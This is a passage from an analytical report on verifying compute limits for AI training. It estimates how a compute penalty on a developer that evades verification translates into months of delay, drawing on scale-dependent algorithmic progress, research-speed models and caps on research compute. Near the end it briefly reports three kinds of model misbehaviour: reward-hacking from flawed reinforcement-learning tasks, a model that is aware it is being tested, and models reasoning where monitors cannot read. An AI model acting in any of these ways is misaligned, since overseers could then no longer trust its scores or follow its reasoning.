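| 60× a year | Scher: catch-up progress, 2023–2025, weighted average | 3.2 months |

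## Whether one progress rate holds at every scale

Every delay calculated so far uses a single value of *g*, which assumes that a better method cuts the compute needed by the same factor in small and large runs. On a chart of capability against the logarithm of training compute, such a method shifts the whole line to the left, and the size of the shift gives the saving. A scale-dependent innovation makes the line steeper instead, so the saving grows with the size of the run.

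If much of algorithmic progress comes from innovations that help more at larger scales, an evader will probably gain less from a new method than a compliant developer who adopts it on the same day, because hiding a run reduces the compute that goes into training.

### Retraining old networks

The most direct test comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Hans Gundlach and colleagues published in November 2025 and revised a year later. They trained old and new networks on the same web text and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same loss. The networks ranged from an LSTM, the design that transformers replaced, to a transformer with current refinements. They also trained a "Retro" transformer, close to the 2017 original, with four of those refinements undone. The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

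The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times as much to reach the better loss of 4.4. Epoch AI places these two points at about 10¹⁵ and 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so the transformer's advantage roughly quadrupled while compute grew thirtyfold.

By contrast, the gap between the Retro and modern transformers, which reflects refinements since 2017, was small and hardly changed with scale. The savings that Gundlach and colleagues had measured for the four refinements one at a time multiply to 3.55×, but the four together gave only 1.33×. Multiplying the published savings of separate techniques is therefore likely to overestimate *g*.

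Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to about 10²³ FLOP, their estimate of frontier compute in 2025. They based this estimate on a trend across many notable models, and the largest runs were already far bigger. At 10²³ FLOP, the total gain over the LSTM is 21,400×. The switch to early transformers accounts for 846×, and the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens accounts for nearly 10×. Both gains depend on scale, and together they make up 91% of the total in logarithmic terms.

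For 2012 to 2023, the period behind the older estimate of 3× a year, the same method gives 6,930×. Scale-dependent changes account for a factor of 2,700, leaving only 2.6 for everything else. The revised version halves the total to 3,360× but barely changes the scale-dependent share, now 88%.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest transformer runs used about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the LSTM runs less than 10¹⁷, so the figure for 10²³ FLOP is an extrapolation at least five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation heroic and points out that the strength of scale dependence could change with scale. The total in the revised paper is 3,360×, but other plausible assumptions give values from 485× to 35,860×.

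Some evidence suggests that the curves overestimate the transformer's advantage. They give an advantage of 91× at the 2017 frontier, while Gundlach and colleagues cite earlier estimates of 60× and 20–50× at similar scales. The LSTM may also have done badly because nobody has spent years learning how to scale it. Researchers long believed that SGD, an older training procedure, was much worse for transformers than its successor, Adam, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap. Better settings for LSTMs could similarly shrink the transformer's advantage.

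The experiments also leave out improvements in data and post-training. Epoch AI observes that models have recently become more capable without much growth in training compute, a trend that is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent innovations.

Evidence from newer methods supports scale dependence but doesn't establish how large it is. In a mixture-of-experts model, only a few of the many sub-networks work on each token. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that this reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2 at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that found a saving of 7× at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. Both found that the saving grows with compute, so the two disagree badly: the first study's trend implies a saving below 7× at 10²⁰ FLOP, where the second found 20×. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms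 advance capabilities* describes an earlier set of experiments that left out a full mixture-of-experts model because the researchers didn't have enough compute to test one.

Some methods help small training runs more than large ones. According to Forethought, one study of data filtering, which removes poor text before training, found that it helps small runs but that a large enough run does best without it. An evader with little compute would therefore gain more from filtering than a leading company would.

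### What scale dependence does to a penalty

Suppose a new method's gain over the old one grows with compute as *a*C^*s*, where *a* is a constant and *s* describes how strongly the gain depends on scale. A developer who spends *C* on a run with the new method gets an effective compute, measured in units of the old method, of

C × aC^s = aC^(1+s).

An evader with the same chips and a penalty of *M* gets only C/M of useful training out of them, and so an effective compute of a(C/M)^(1+s). Dividing the open developer's figure by the evader's gives the penalty in units of the old method:

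M^(1+s).

If the gain is the same at every scale, *s* is zero and the penalty is *M*. The two measured gains give *s* = ln(26/6.3) / ln 30, or about 0.42, which raises a penalty of 3 to 3^1.42, or about 4.7. The evader loses a factor of 3 because less compute goes into training, and another factor of 1.6 because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is smaller in a smaller run.

The fitted curves in the revised paper give nearly the same result. Reducible loss falls as C^(−0.093) for the transformer and as C^(−0.067) for the LSTM. To match a transformer whose compute has doubled, the LSTM's compute must grow by a factor of 2^(0.093/0.067), so 1 + *s* is the ratio of the two exponents, about 1.39. A penalty of 3 then becomes 4.6. The converted penalty is much less sensitive to errors in *s* than the extrapolation is. Changing *s* by 0.05 changes the predicted gain at 10²³ FLOP by a factor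 of 2.5, but the converted penalty by only 6%.

These numbers are illustrative, because even the largest run behind them used about ten million times less compute than the EU's threshold, and they are measured relative to a network that no evader would train today. For the next innovation, *s* could be larger, zero or, as with data filtering, negative.

Penalties of 4.7 and 3 also describe the same setback in different units, just as 3 miles and 4.8 kilometres are the same distance. In both cases, the evader needs three times as much compute as an open developer who uses the same methods.

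To convert the penalty to months, the penalty and the progress rate must be in the same units. Suppose that, measured against current methods, algorithmic progress cuts the required compute threefold a year. In units of the old method, that is 4.7-fold a year. A penalty of 3 at a rate of 3 gives 12 months, and so does a penalty of 4.7 at a rate of 4.7. Mixing the units gives 8.5 months for a penalty of 3 at a rate of 4.7, or 17 months for a penalty of 4.7 at a rate of 3.

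The same mistake can occur with penalties for lost learning. If a verifier uses a scaling curve fitted to old methods to convert a rise in loss into compute, the result is already in units of old-method compute. Raising it to the power 1 + *s* would count the effect of scale twice.

### Progress on a fixed set of chips

An evader who can't add chips needs to know how fast methods improve at a fixed scale. Forethought reports that the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 drops from 21,400× to 155× if compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP throughout. Efficiency then doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7.

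A penalty of 3 amounts to a delay of 11 months if the doubling time is 7 months, and 21 months if it is 13. But the 155× figure is in units of LSTM compute, and in those units the penalty is 4.7, which gives a delay of about 29 months at the 13-month doubling time. These estimates all rest on the same small experiments, but they show how much the delay can change when the progress rate comes from training runs that grow over time and the evader's runs stay the same size.

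Even 29 months is an average over very uneven progress, since nearly all of the 155× gain comes from the switch to transformers. An evader with a fixed set of chips would have got most of that gain in one step and then very little for years. A delay calculated from the average rate is too long if another such step comes soon and far too short if none comes.

Gundlach and colleagues give the extreme example of a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in how much compute each one gets, with compute growing at the historical rate. The models' efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it doesn't rise when measured against ordinary transformers, because the example assumes a constant twofold saving over them. Entering 63% a year into the formula gives a delay of 27 months for a penalty of 3, but an evader with fixed chips would never make up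 the penalty, because the example includes no new algorithms.

Forethought concludes that a cap on the size of training runs would hold for longer than people have assumed. If much of the yearly fall in required compute happens only because runs grow, the cap would also prevent part of that fall. This would weaken the case for the research restrictions in MIRI's draft agreement.

That conclusion is more secure for pretraining than for capability as a whole. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has driven much of the recent improvement in reasoning. According to Forethought, no study has cleanly measured how the compute saved by reinforcement learning depends on the size of the run. Forethought suspects that this saving also depends on scale, because a model has to solve a problem at least occasionally before training can reinforce the solution. It describes the evidence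 as inconclusive.

### Measuring again every few months

Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the distortion is small if companies measure progress often enough. A software intelligence explosion is a runaway acceleration in which AI systems improve their own algorithms without more computing hardware. Forecasts of one depend on how fast algorithms improve at constant compute, which an evader with a fixed number of chips also needs to know.

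Davidson explains the distortion with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another, with better methods, with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The scaling curve for its 2025 methods shows that they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. But part of that gain exists only because the 2026 run was larger. To remove that part, the company would train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP, then compare it with the same curve. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5×. If evading verification reduces effective compute by a factor of 3, the correction lengthens the estimated delay from 11 months to 14.

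The distortion is modest here because compute only tripled between the two measurements. For an innovation with *s* = 0.42, as large as the switch from LSTMs to transformers, a thousandfold increase in compute after its discovery raises the measured gain by a factor of 18. Tripling compute over a year raises the gain by a factor of 1.6, and three months of growth at that pace raises it by only 12%. At the next measurement the innovation is already part of the baseline, so later growth in compute adds nothing to the measured rate.

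This is a good answer for rates that companies calculate this way, but Davidson is guessing that they do, based on rumours of gains of 10× a year. It doesn't work for estimates that compare models across a decade, such as the 3× a year for 2012 to 2023.

It also helps only an evader that trains near the frontier. In another of Davidson's hypothetical examples, a mixture-of-experts design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP but only 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP. Even if a leading company measured the fourfold gain perfectly, the figure would be wrong for an evader whose hidden runs are far smaller.

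### A rate pooled from different scales

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows that whether an intelligence explosion happens can depend heavily on the rate of efficiency progress. Tadepalli, an economist at the research institute GovAI, models AI research as a set of tasks, some of which AI can do. In this model, an intelligence explosion requires AI both to take over more of the tasks fast enough and to need less and less compute for the ones it already does, which is efficiency progress. An explosion happens in 49% of the simulations overall, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%.

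Tadepalli's central rate is equivalent to *g* = 2.5, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. A penalty of 3 would give a delay of 14 months at the central rate and 6.5 to 31 months across the range. The central rate is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the fall in the price of using models, excluding the part due to cheaper hardware, because the model concerns the cost of running AI researchers, not training them. Two estimates for training, one for language models and one for image classifiers, get a sixth each.

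The last sixth of the weight goes to the 2.6× gain that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale. Over 11 years, that gain averages 9% a year. At that rate, a 3× penalty would last more than 12 years. Leaving out this estimate would raise the average to about 3× a year and shorten the delay to 12 months.

Including the 9% figure is a reasonable way to acknowledge scale dependence, but the resulting average is hard to apply to an evader. The estimates from growing runs may be too high for an evader whose chips are fixed. The 9% is too low, because a scale-dependent innovation still helps at a fixed scale. For example, the transformer was already 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP. Averaging these rates could give a figure that is about right only by luck.

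### Measurements that would settle it

Davidson wants companies to publish the same measurement that serves as the correction in the example. They would run new algorithms on last year's compute and compare the result with last year's scaling curve. For verification, a company would need to repeat this at several sizes, including the largest run that an evader could plausibly hide. If the gain is the same at each size, a single *g* is good enough. Otherwise, the results give *s* for current methods, so nobody has to infer it from LSTMs.

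A more direct test would skip the conversion. For a penalty of 3, a company could repeatedly train models with its newest methods as they improve, using a third of the compute it used for an older model. The time between the older model and the first smaller run to match it is the equivalent delay for an evader with the same methods. The comparison should use performance on tasks as well as loss, so that it includes gains from better data and reinforcement learning.

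Leading companies have enough compute to do this. A run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft agreement would take 1,000 H100s about a month at the per-chip speed of Meta's Llama run, and would use 0.2% of the compute of the largest run on record. Outside researchers can do less, although Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Davidson point out that most of the useful data is already inside AI companies, and argue for publishing it. A company could release its efficiency ratios and the sizes of the runs behind them without describing the underlying methods.

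## Whether losing compute also slows research

The formula for equivalent delay assumes that training methods improve at the rate *g* regardless of how much compute the evader has. This is a fair assumption for an evader that copies, because it can adopt better methods that other developers publish, however few chips it has. But discovering new methods requires experiments, which take compute. An evader that has to make its own discoveries could therefore lose twice, because each hidden training run achieves less and better methods arrive more slowly.

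### Evaders that copy

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that Chinese companies are four to eight months behind American ones in raw capability, but would need about a year to catch up if the American companies halted. As in Gan's model, catching up takes longer once the leader stops, because much of the followers' progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered.

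For an evader in this position, *g* depends on the leaders' compute and very little on the evader's own. A rule that slows the leaders therefore slows the evader too. The AI Futures Project counts this in favour of domestic limits, since rivals would have weaker models to distil and worse methods to steal. A penalty that falls only on the evader doesn't affect its supply of methods, so the fixed-rate formula applies unchanged. But an evader can also copy much more than published papers, and a compute penalty doesn't delay one that already has the finished model. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research group Forethought, warns that a rival could erase much or all of a lead overnight by stealing algorithmic secrets or a finished model.

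### What past innovations needed

How much an independent evader would lose depends on how much compute it takes to discover a better method. Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in the earlier models they build on. For each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP of the experiments in the paper that introduced it and recorded the speed of the hardware.

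Many of the totals are small. The experiments behind the original transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft agreement leaves unmonitored, could repeat them in under two hours at the per-chip speed of Meta's Llama run. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Several of these do exactly the same calculation faster, so a short test can check them, although it may need many chips at once. The researchers who developed ZeRO, a way of spreading training over a large cluster, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

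Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have made with no more total operations than it took to train GPT-2, or with no more than eight H100s. Each limit rules out only about half of them. The real effect is probably smaller, because researchers with less compute would use it more carefully or run their chips for longer. Barnett's doubts about compute caps are based on this result. Barnett also thinks American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

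If all the innovations were equally valuable and nobody found substitutes for the missing half, ln *g* would halve and every equivalent delay would double. At an original rate of 3× a year, a penalty of 3 would equal a delay of 24 months instead of 12. But the innovations differ greatly in value. The transformer, which produced by far the largest gain in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, falls well below both limits. The Chinchilla study used hundreds of training runs and would almost certainly have exceeded the limit on operations.

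Both limits are also much harsher than a typical compute penalty. Barnett points out that even doubling a limit would make relatively little difference, since the requirements vary over orders of magnitude. Dividing an evader's compute by 3 should also make relatively little difference.

The trend over time supports a larger effect. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the FLOP used to develop each one grew 2.5-fold a year, while the computing speed available per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need five years to perform that many operations. But the trend doesn't prove that good ideas now require so much more compute, because researchers may use more chips simply because they have them.

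Barnett's totals also leave out failed experiments and most of the later, larger runs that test whether a method still works at scale. These larger runs matter because a method's gain can change a great deal with the size of the run, as the LSTM experiments suggest. An evader might find a promising method on a few chips and still not know whether to risk a large hidden run on it. The list also covers only pretraining, and only models whose developers described their methods openly.

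### A model in which research depends on compute

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker start from the opposite assumption in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, compute for experiments is the only thing that limits algorithmic progress:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

*A* is the efficiency of current methods, *E* is the compute going into experiments, λ describes how strongly extra experiments speed up research, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the percentage rate of improvement is proportional to E^λ / A^β. As methods improve, the same amount of experimentation produces ever smaller percentage gains, so progress can stay exponential only if *E* keeps growing. If *E* grows by a factor of *k* each year, the progress rate settles at

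g = k^(λ/β).

Whitfill and colleagues measure capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent can complete with a given success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled every seven months, and OpenAI's compute for training and experiments grew at nearly the same rate. The model implies that halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

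Under OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model predicts that AI will first complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period.

The model isn't about evaders, but it implies a larger penalty for one that does its own research. In the long run, *A* is proportional to E^(λ/β). If hiding costs the evader a factor of *M* in its experiments as well as its training runs, its methods end up worse by M^(λ/β), and its effective compute falls by a factor of

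M^(1+λ/β).

Whitfill and colleagues estimate *g* at about 3.5. Compute that doubles every seven months grows 3.3× a year, so λ/β is about 1.05, and a penalty of 3 in compute becomes a penalty of about 9.5 in effective compute. If the evader's compute grows as fast as an open developer's, the evader lags by 11 months, because it is like an open developer with a third of the compute, which is what open developers had 11 months ago. The fixed-rate formula gives a lag of only 5.4 months for the same growth in methods and compute. The 11-month lag would take time to build up, since the evader starts with the same methods as everyone else.

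For an evader with a fixed set of chips, the model predicts that exponential progress comes to an end. If its methods were improving at the rate *g* when its chips stopped growing, cancelling a penalty of *M* takes

t = (M^β − 1) / (β × ln g) years,

and M^λ times as long if the penalty also applies to its experiments. The table shows the results for a penalty of 3 and an initial *g* of 3. Whitfill and colleagues estimate only the ratio of λ to β, so the ranges run from λ = β = 0.5 to λ = β = 1.

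| Evader with fixed chips | Time to cancel a penalty of 3 |
| --- | --- |
| Copies developers whose methods keep improving | 12 months |
| Does its own research, with no penalty on experiments | 16 to 22 months |
| Does its own research, with the same penalty on experiments | 28 to 65 months |

Only good evidence that the evader can't copy would justify counting on more than the 12 months in the top row.

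There is less evidence for the equation than for the trend. Whitfill and colleagues tested it on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose members share their methods but differ in training compute. Time horizons rose with compute in a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, with much the same slope in both families. This supports the link between training compute and capability, but doesn't show whether researchers with less compute discover less. That is hard to determine from the historical record, because compute, the number of researchers and the quality of methods all grew together.

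An appendix adds human researchers, *L*, to the model by replacing *E* with E^(1−α) × L^α. If compute and labour carry equal weight, α is 0.5, and a threefold cut in experiments reduces total research effort by a factor of only 1.7. Compute then matters less to an evader with plenty of good researchers, provided they are human, because AI researchers would need compute too.

### When AI does the research

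AI systems that do research also run on chips. As they take over more of the work, losing compute means fewer AI researchers as well as fewer experiments. Parrack uses this to argue that the United States has room to slow its frontier research. It has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and the more research AI does, the more this advantage speeds up US research.

Losing compute slows research far less than proportionally, because research is hard to divide among parallel workers. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this may make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. On these figures, research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. If the same relationship holds for an evader, a penalty of 3 slows its research by a factor of about 1.75, and the delay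 at *g* = 3 grows from 12 months to 21. This estimate lies between the fixed-rate formula's result and the harsher cases in the table, but it relies on Parrack's 1.9, which is a rough figure for companies competing openly.

AI is already speeding up research at the frontier. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, based on METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. This speedup is hard to reconcile with a model in which only experiments matter, and Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model rules out an explosion driven by software alone.

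Whether such an explosion is possible depends on how far AI systems that do research can make up for scarce experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that a shortage of compute need not stop one until its late stages. If that is right, an evader with capable AI systems could keep improving its methods for some time with few experiments. It would still need chips to run those systems, so a penalty on all its compute would slow it down, but by less than the equation of Whitfill and colleagues predicts.

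### A cap on research compute

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, has built a model that includes these feedbacks, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In the model, AI first automates coding and then acquires "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, while limited compute for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slow it down. The project has used this model to project the effects of several restrictions on open developers who comply. None of these projections covers an evader, but they show how misleading a fixed rate can be.

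Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies spend no more than 15% of their compute on improving capabilities. The cap covers running experiments, generating training data, training stronger models and any AI work that supports these. In their example, a company without a cap spends 64% of its compute on such work, plus another 2% on serving customers whose conversations it later trains on. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

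Cutting the share from about 65% to 15% divides the compute by 4.3. Entering that factor in the formula as a penalty gives 7.6 months at *g* = 10 and 16 months at *g* = 3. The projected year falls between the two, but the formula and the model use different methods.

In the formula, the delay doesn't depend on how far away the capability is. The developer loses a factor of 4.3 once, and algorithmic progress makes up for it at the usual rate. If the cap also slows research, the delay is longer the further away the capability is. Under Parrack's relationship, a 4.3-fold cut makes research about 2.1 times slower. An intelligence explosion that was 11 months away would then take 23 months, a delay of a year. If it was only three months away, the delay would be a little over three months, less than half of what the formula gives at *g* = 10. This calculation is much cruder than the AI Futures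 Project's model, but it shows how a dynamic model can give a longer delay than the formula in one case and a shorter one in another.

Acceleration from AI shortens the delay. If AI made methods improve 1.7 times as fast as a historical rate of 10× a year, *g* would be 50, and progress would cancel the factor of 4.3 in 4.5 months. Growth in the company's total compute also helps it recover, but an evader that can't buy chips doesn't have this benefit. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a variant of the same model, puts growth in the model's compute projection at about 180% a year. At that rate, 15% of the company's compute after 17 months would equal 65% of its starting compute.

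As the AI Futures Project points out, most of the extra time from a constant cap comes at relatively low capability levels, whereas slowing down is most valuable late in an intelligence explosion. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) likewise value the cap for its immediate slowdown and would ideally combine it with limits on using the newest models for research.

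### A late training run and a slower research cycle

The smallest projection is that Anthropic's six-week delay to one pretraining run would cause a setback of two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. At *g* = 10, a complete standstill of six weeks would be equivalent to a penalty of 1.3, and a delay of two or three days to a penalty of less than 1.02.

The difference arises because research continues while the run waits. After six weeks at *g* = 10, methods are 1.3 times as efficient, so a run that would have taken four months takes just over three and finishes two weeks late instead of six. Meanwhile, the company can use the idle chips for experiments and keep improving the models it already has. Counting a six-week delay to a single run as six weeks of lost progress would overstate its effect about fifteenfold.

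Restrictions on every generation of models have the opposite result. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated such a rule in the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about twice that long, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Each new model starts helping with research later, so its successor also arrives later, and the delays accumulate across generations. The delays remain fairly short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

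If an evader's penalty affects only one large run, the evader can keep improving its methods and lose little time. If the penalty slows the experiments and AI researchers behind every new model, the losses accumulate as they do under a waiting period.

The dynamic models are no more certain than the fixed rate. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its model's inputs are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses. In August 2026, even its most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November. Lifland and colleagues then inferred an acceleration of that size from METR's report. In the variant by ronbodkin, AI improves only slowly at judging whether an experimental result will be useful in practice. Changing that one assumption moves the date at which AI outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks from June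 2027 to February 2029, with no restriction on anyone. That 20-month shift is longer than the delay Larsen and Dean expect from their cap.

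## Whether one multiplier can describe a whole development programme

A single *M* is misleading if evading verification greatly increases the compute needed for the largest training run but hardly affects other work, such as experiments, reinforcement learning (training a model by having it practise tasks and reinforcing what works) and inference (running finished models). A verification design can also have effects that aren't multipliers.

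### Stages with different penalties

Suppose an open programme uses *C* FLOP in total, and stage *i* takes a share *w*ᵢ of it. If evading verification multiplies the compute for that stage by *M*ᵢ, the evader needs *w*ᵢ*M*ᵢ*C* for it. Adding up the stages and dividing by *C* gives the penalty for the whole programme:

M = Σ wᵢMᵢ.

If half of the compute has a penalty of 3 and the other half has none, *M* is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. At *g* = 3, the equivalent delay is 7.6 months, compared with 12 months if all of the compute had the penalty.

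The compute shares in the formula must come from the open programme. In this example, the evader uses three times as much compute on the penalised half of the work as on the other half, so 75% of its actual compute goes into penalised work. Entering 75% in the formula gives a multiplier of 2.5, which is too high because the 75% already reflects the penalty.

Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. If a programme's largest run takes a tenth of its compute, and nothing else has to be hidden, a penalty of 3 on that run raises the total by 20%. That increase equals two months of algorithmic progress at *g* = 3.

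More recent evidence is consistent with this but doesn't include a breakdown. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, and many took far less. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it. Kaplan also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in future without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP, which is the threshold in California and New York laws. If all of a developer's runs are below a rule's threshold, it has no run to hide, so every *M*ᵢ is 1.

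A severe penalty matters even if it affects only a small stage. Scher and Thiergart's network cap slows large training runs a hundredfold. If such runs make up a tenth of a programme and the rest is unaffected, *M* is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 = 10.9, which is equivalent to 26 months of algorithmic progress at *g* = 3.

The compute shares should come from the evader's own programme, which may differ greatly from a leading company's. Suppose a leading company spends 10 units of compute on its largest run and 90 on experiments. An evader that copies published methods might skip 80 of those 90 units. The largest run then accounts for half of the remaining compute, and a penalty of 3 on it gives an *M* of 2, instead of the leading company's 1.2. The copier still needs far less compute than the leading company did, but verification removes a larger part of its advantage.

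The formula also keeps the mix of stages fixed. An evader can do less of the stages that verification burdens most, just as people buy more chicken when beef becomes more expensive, so the formula overstates the penalty. In a standard economic model (Cobb–Douglas), a developer spends the same share of its budget on each stage however large that stage's multiplier, and the programme's penalty is the product of the terms *M*ᵢ^*w*ᵢ. For the half-and-half example this gives 3^0.5 = 1.73, or six months. Nobody has measured how easily the stages of AI development can replace each other, so the true figure could be close to 2 or well below 1.73.

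However, both versions assume that the evader can move chips between stages. If only some of its chips can take part in the largest run, that run takes three times as long, the full penalty, however many chips are free for experiments.

### Gains that pretraining loss misses

The penalty for lost learning covers only pretraining, and figures that Kaplan published in December 2026 show how much this leaves out. They combine OpenAI's loss record with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as 机器之心 reports:

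| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. On the corrected Chinchilla curve, with an irreducible loss between 0.3 and 0.6, the difference in loss corresponds to only 2–4% more compute. If Anthropic's scale matches Epoch AI's public index, 22 points is about 19 months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

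Anthropic's models show a smaller gap of the same kind. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

The near-identical losses make sense if the later models share a base model. AI Futures Project guesses in *Making sense of OpenAI's models* that OpenAI builds its reasoning models by further training existing base models, partly with reinforcement learning on problems a computer can grade. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase concludes from the loss record that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from this further training and the shift to reasoning.

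Reinforcement learning needs its own penalty, which an engineer could in principle measure. OpenAI's *introducing o3 and o4 mini* reports that more compute improves performance in reinforcement learning, as it does in pretraining, and that compute for both training and reasoning rose another tenfold. A curve of test scores against that training compute would show how much extra compute an evader needs to make up for a given loss of performance. Reinforcement learning's share of training compute also changes quickly. If it starts at 1% of the compute used for pretraining, two tenfold increases make the two stages use equal amounts.

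### Kaplan's objections to a limit on loss

Kaplan published the figures in reply to Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that companies agree on common limits for their models and not exceed them until they understand AI behaviour better. Kaplan considers pretraining loss an excellent research tool but raises three objections to basing a limit on it.

The table shows that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 is more capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that loss tends to put a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

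Kaplan also warns that companies could make their loss look worse at almost no cost, since customers don't pay for a low loss. To make a capability score look worse, they would have to sell a weaker product or lie about it, and auditors are more likely to notice a lie.

The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Flawed reinforcement learning tasks can teach a model to chase scores, and Anthropic has linked some recent incidents to such tasks. In Anthropic's automated audits, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest of four recent Claude models to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most aware that it was being tested. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that models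 with stronger pretraining do more of their reasoning where monitors can't read it.

The first objection applies less to Pachocki's proposal than this suggests, because the proposal refers to limits based on loss "and other measurements". Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes that wording and raises a different problem. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token without making them better. A verifier who uses loss to estimate a penalty should therefore compare runs that split text the same way.

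Kaplan's argument is about companies that openly accept a limit, but most of it also applies to evaders. A design that makes pretraining less efficient but does not affect reinforcement learning gives an evader the same reason to shift toward reinforcement learning, so a penalty based on pretraining loss overstates the evader's setback. The objection about manipulation matters less, because a verifier would estimate *M* from its own test runs rather than from figures the evader supplies.

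### Inference, tools and restricted assets

Capability can also rise after all training has ended. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) pointed out that governments were writing AI laws assuming that larger pretraining runs lead to more advanced models, while companies were turning to reasoning at inference. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, divides the gains that don't come from a better base model into three main kinds.

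Inference gains come from spending more compute on each answer. With one such new technique, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Within limits, a developer can therefore replace pretraining compute with inference compute.

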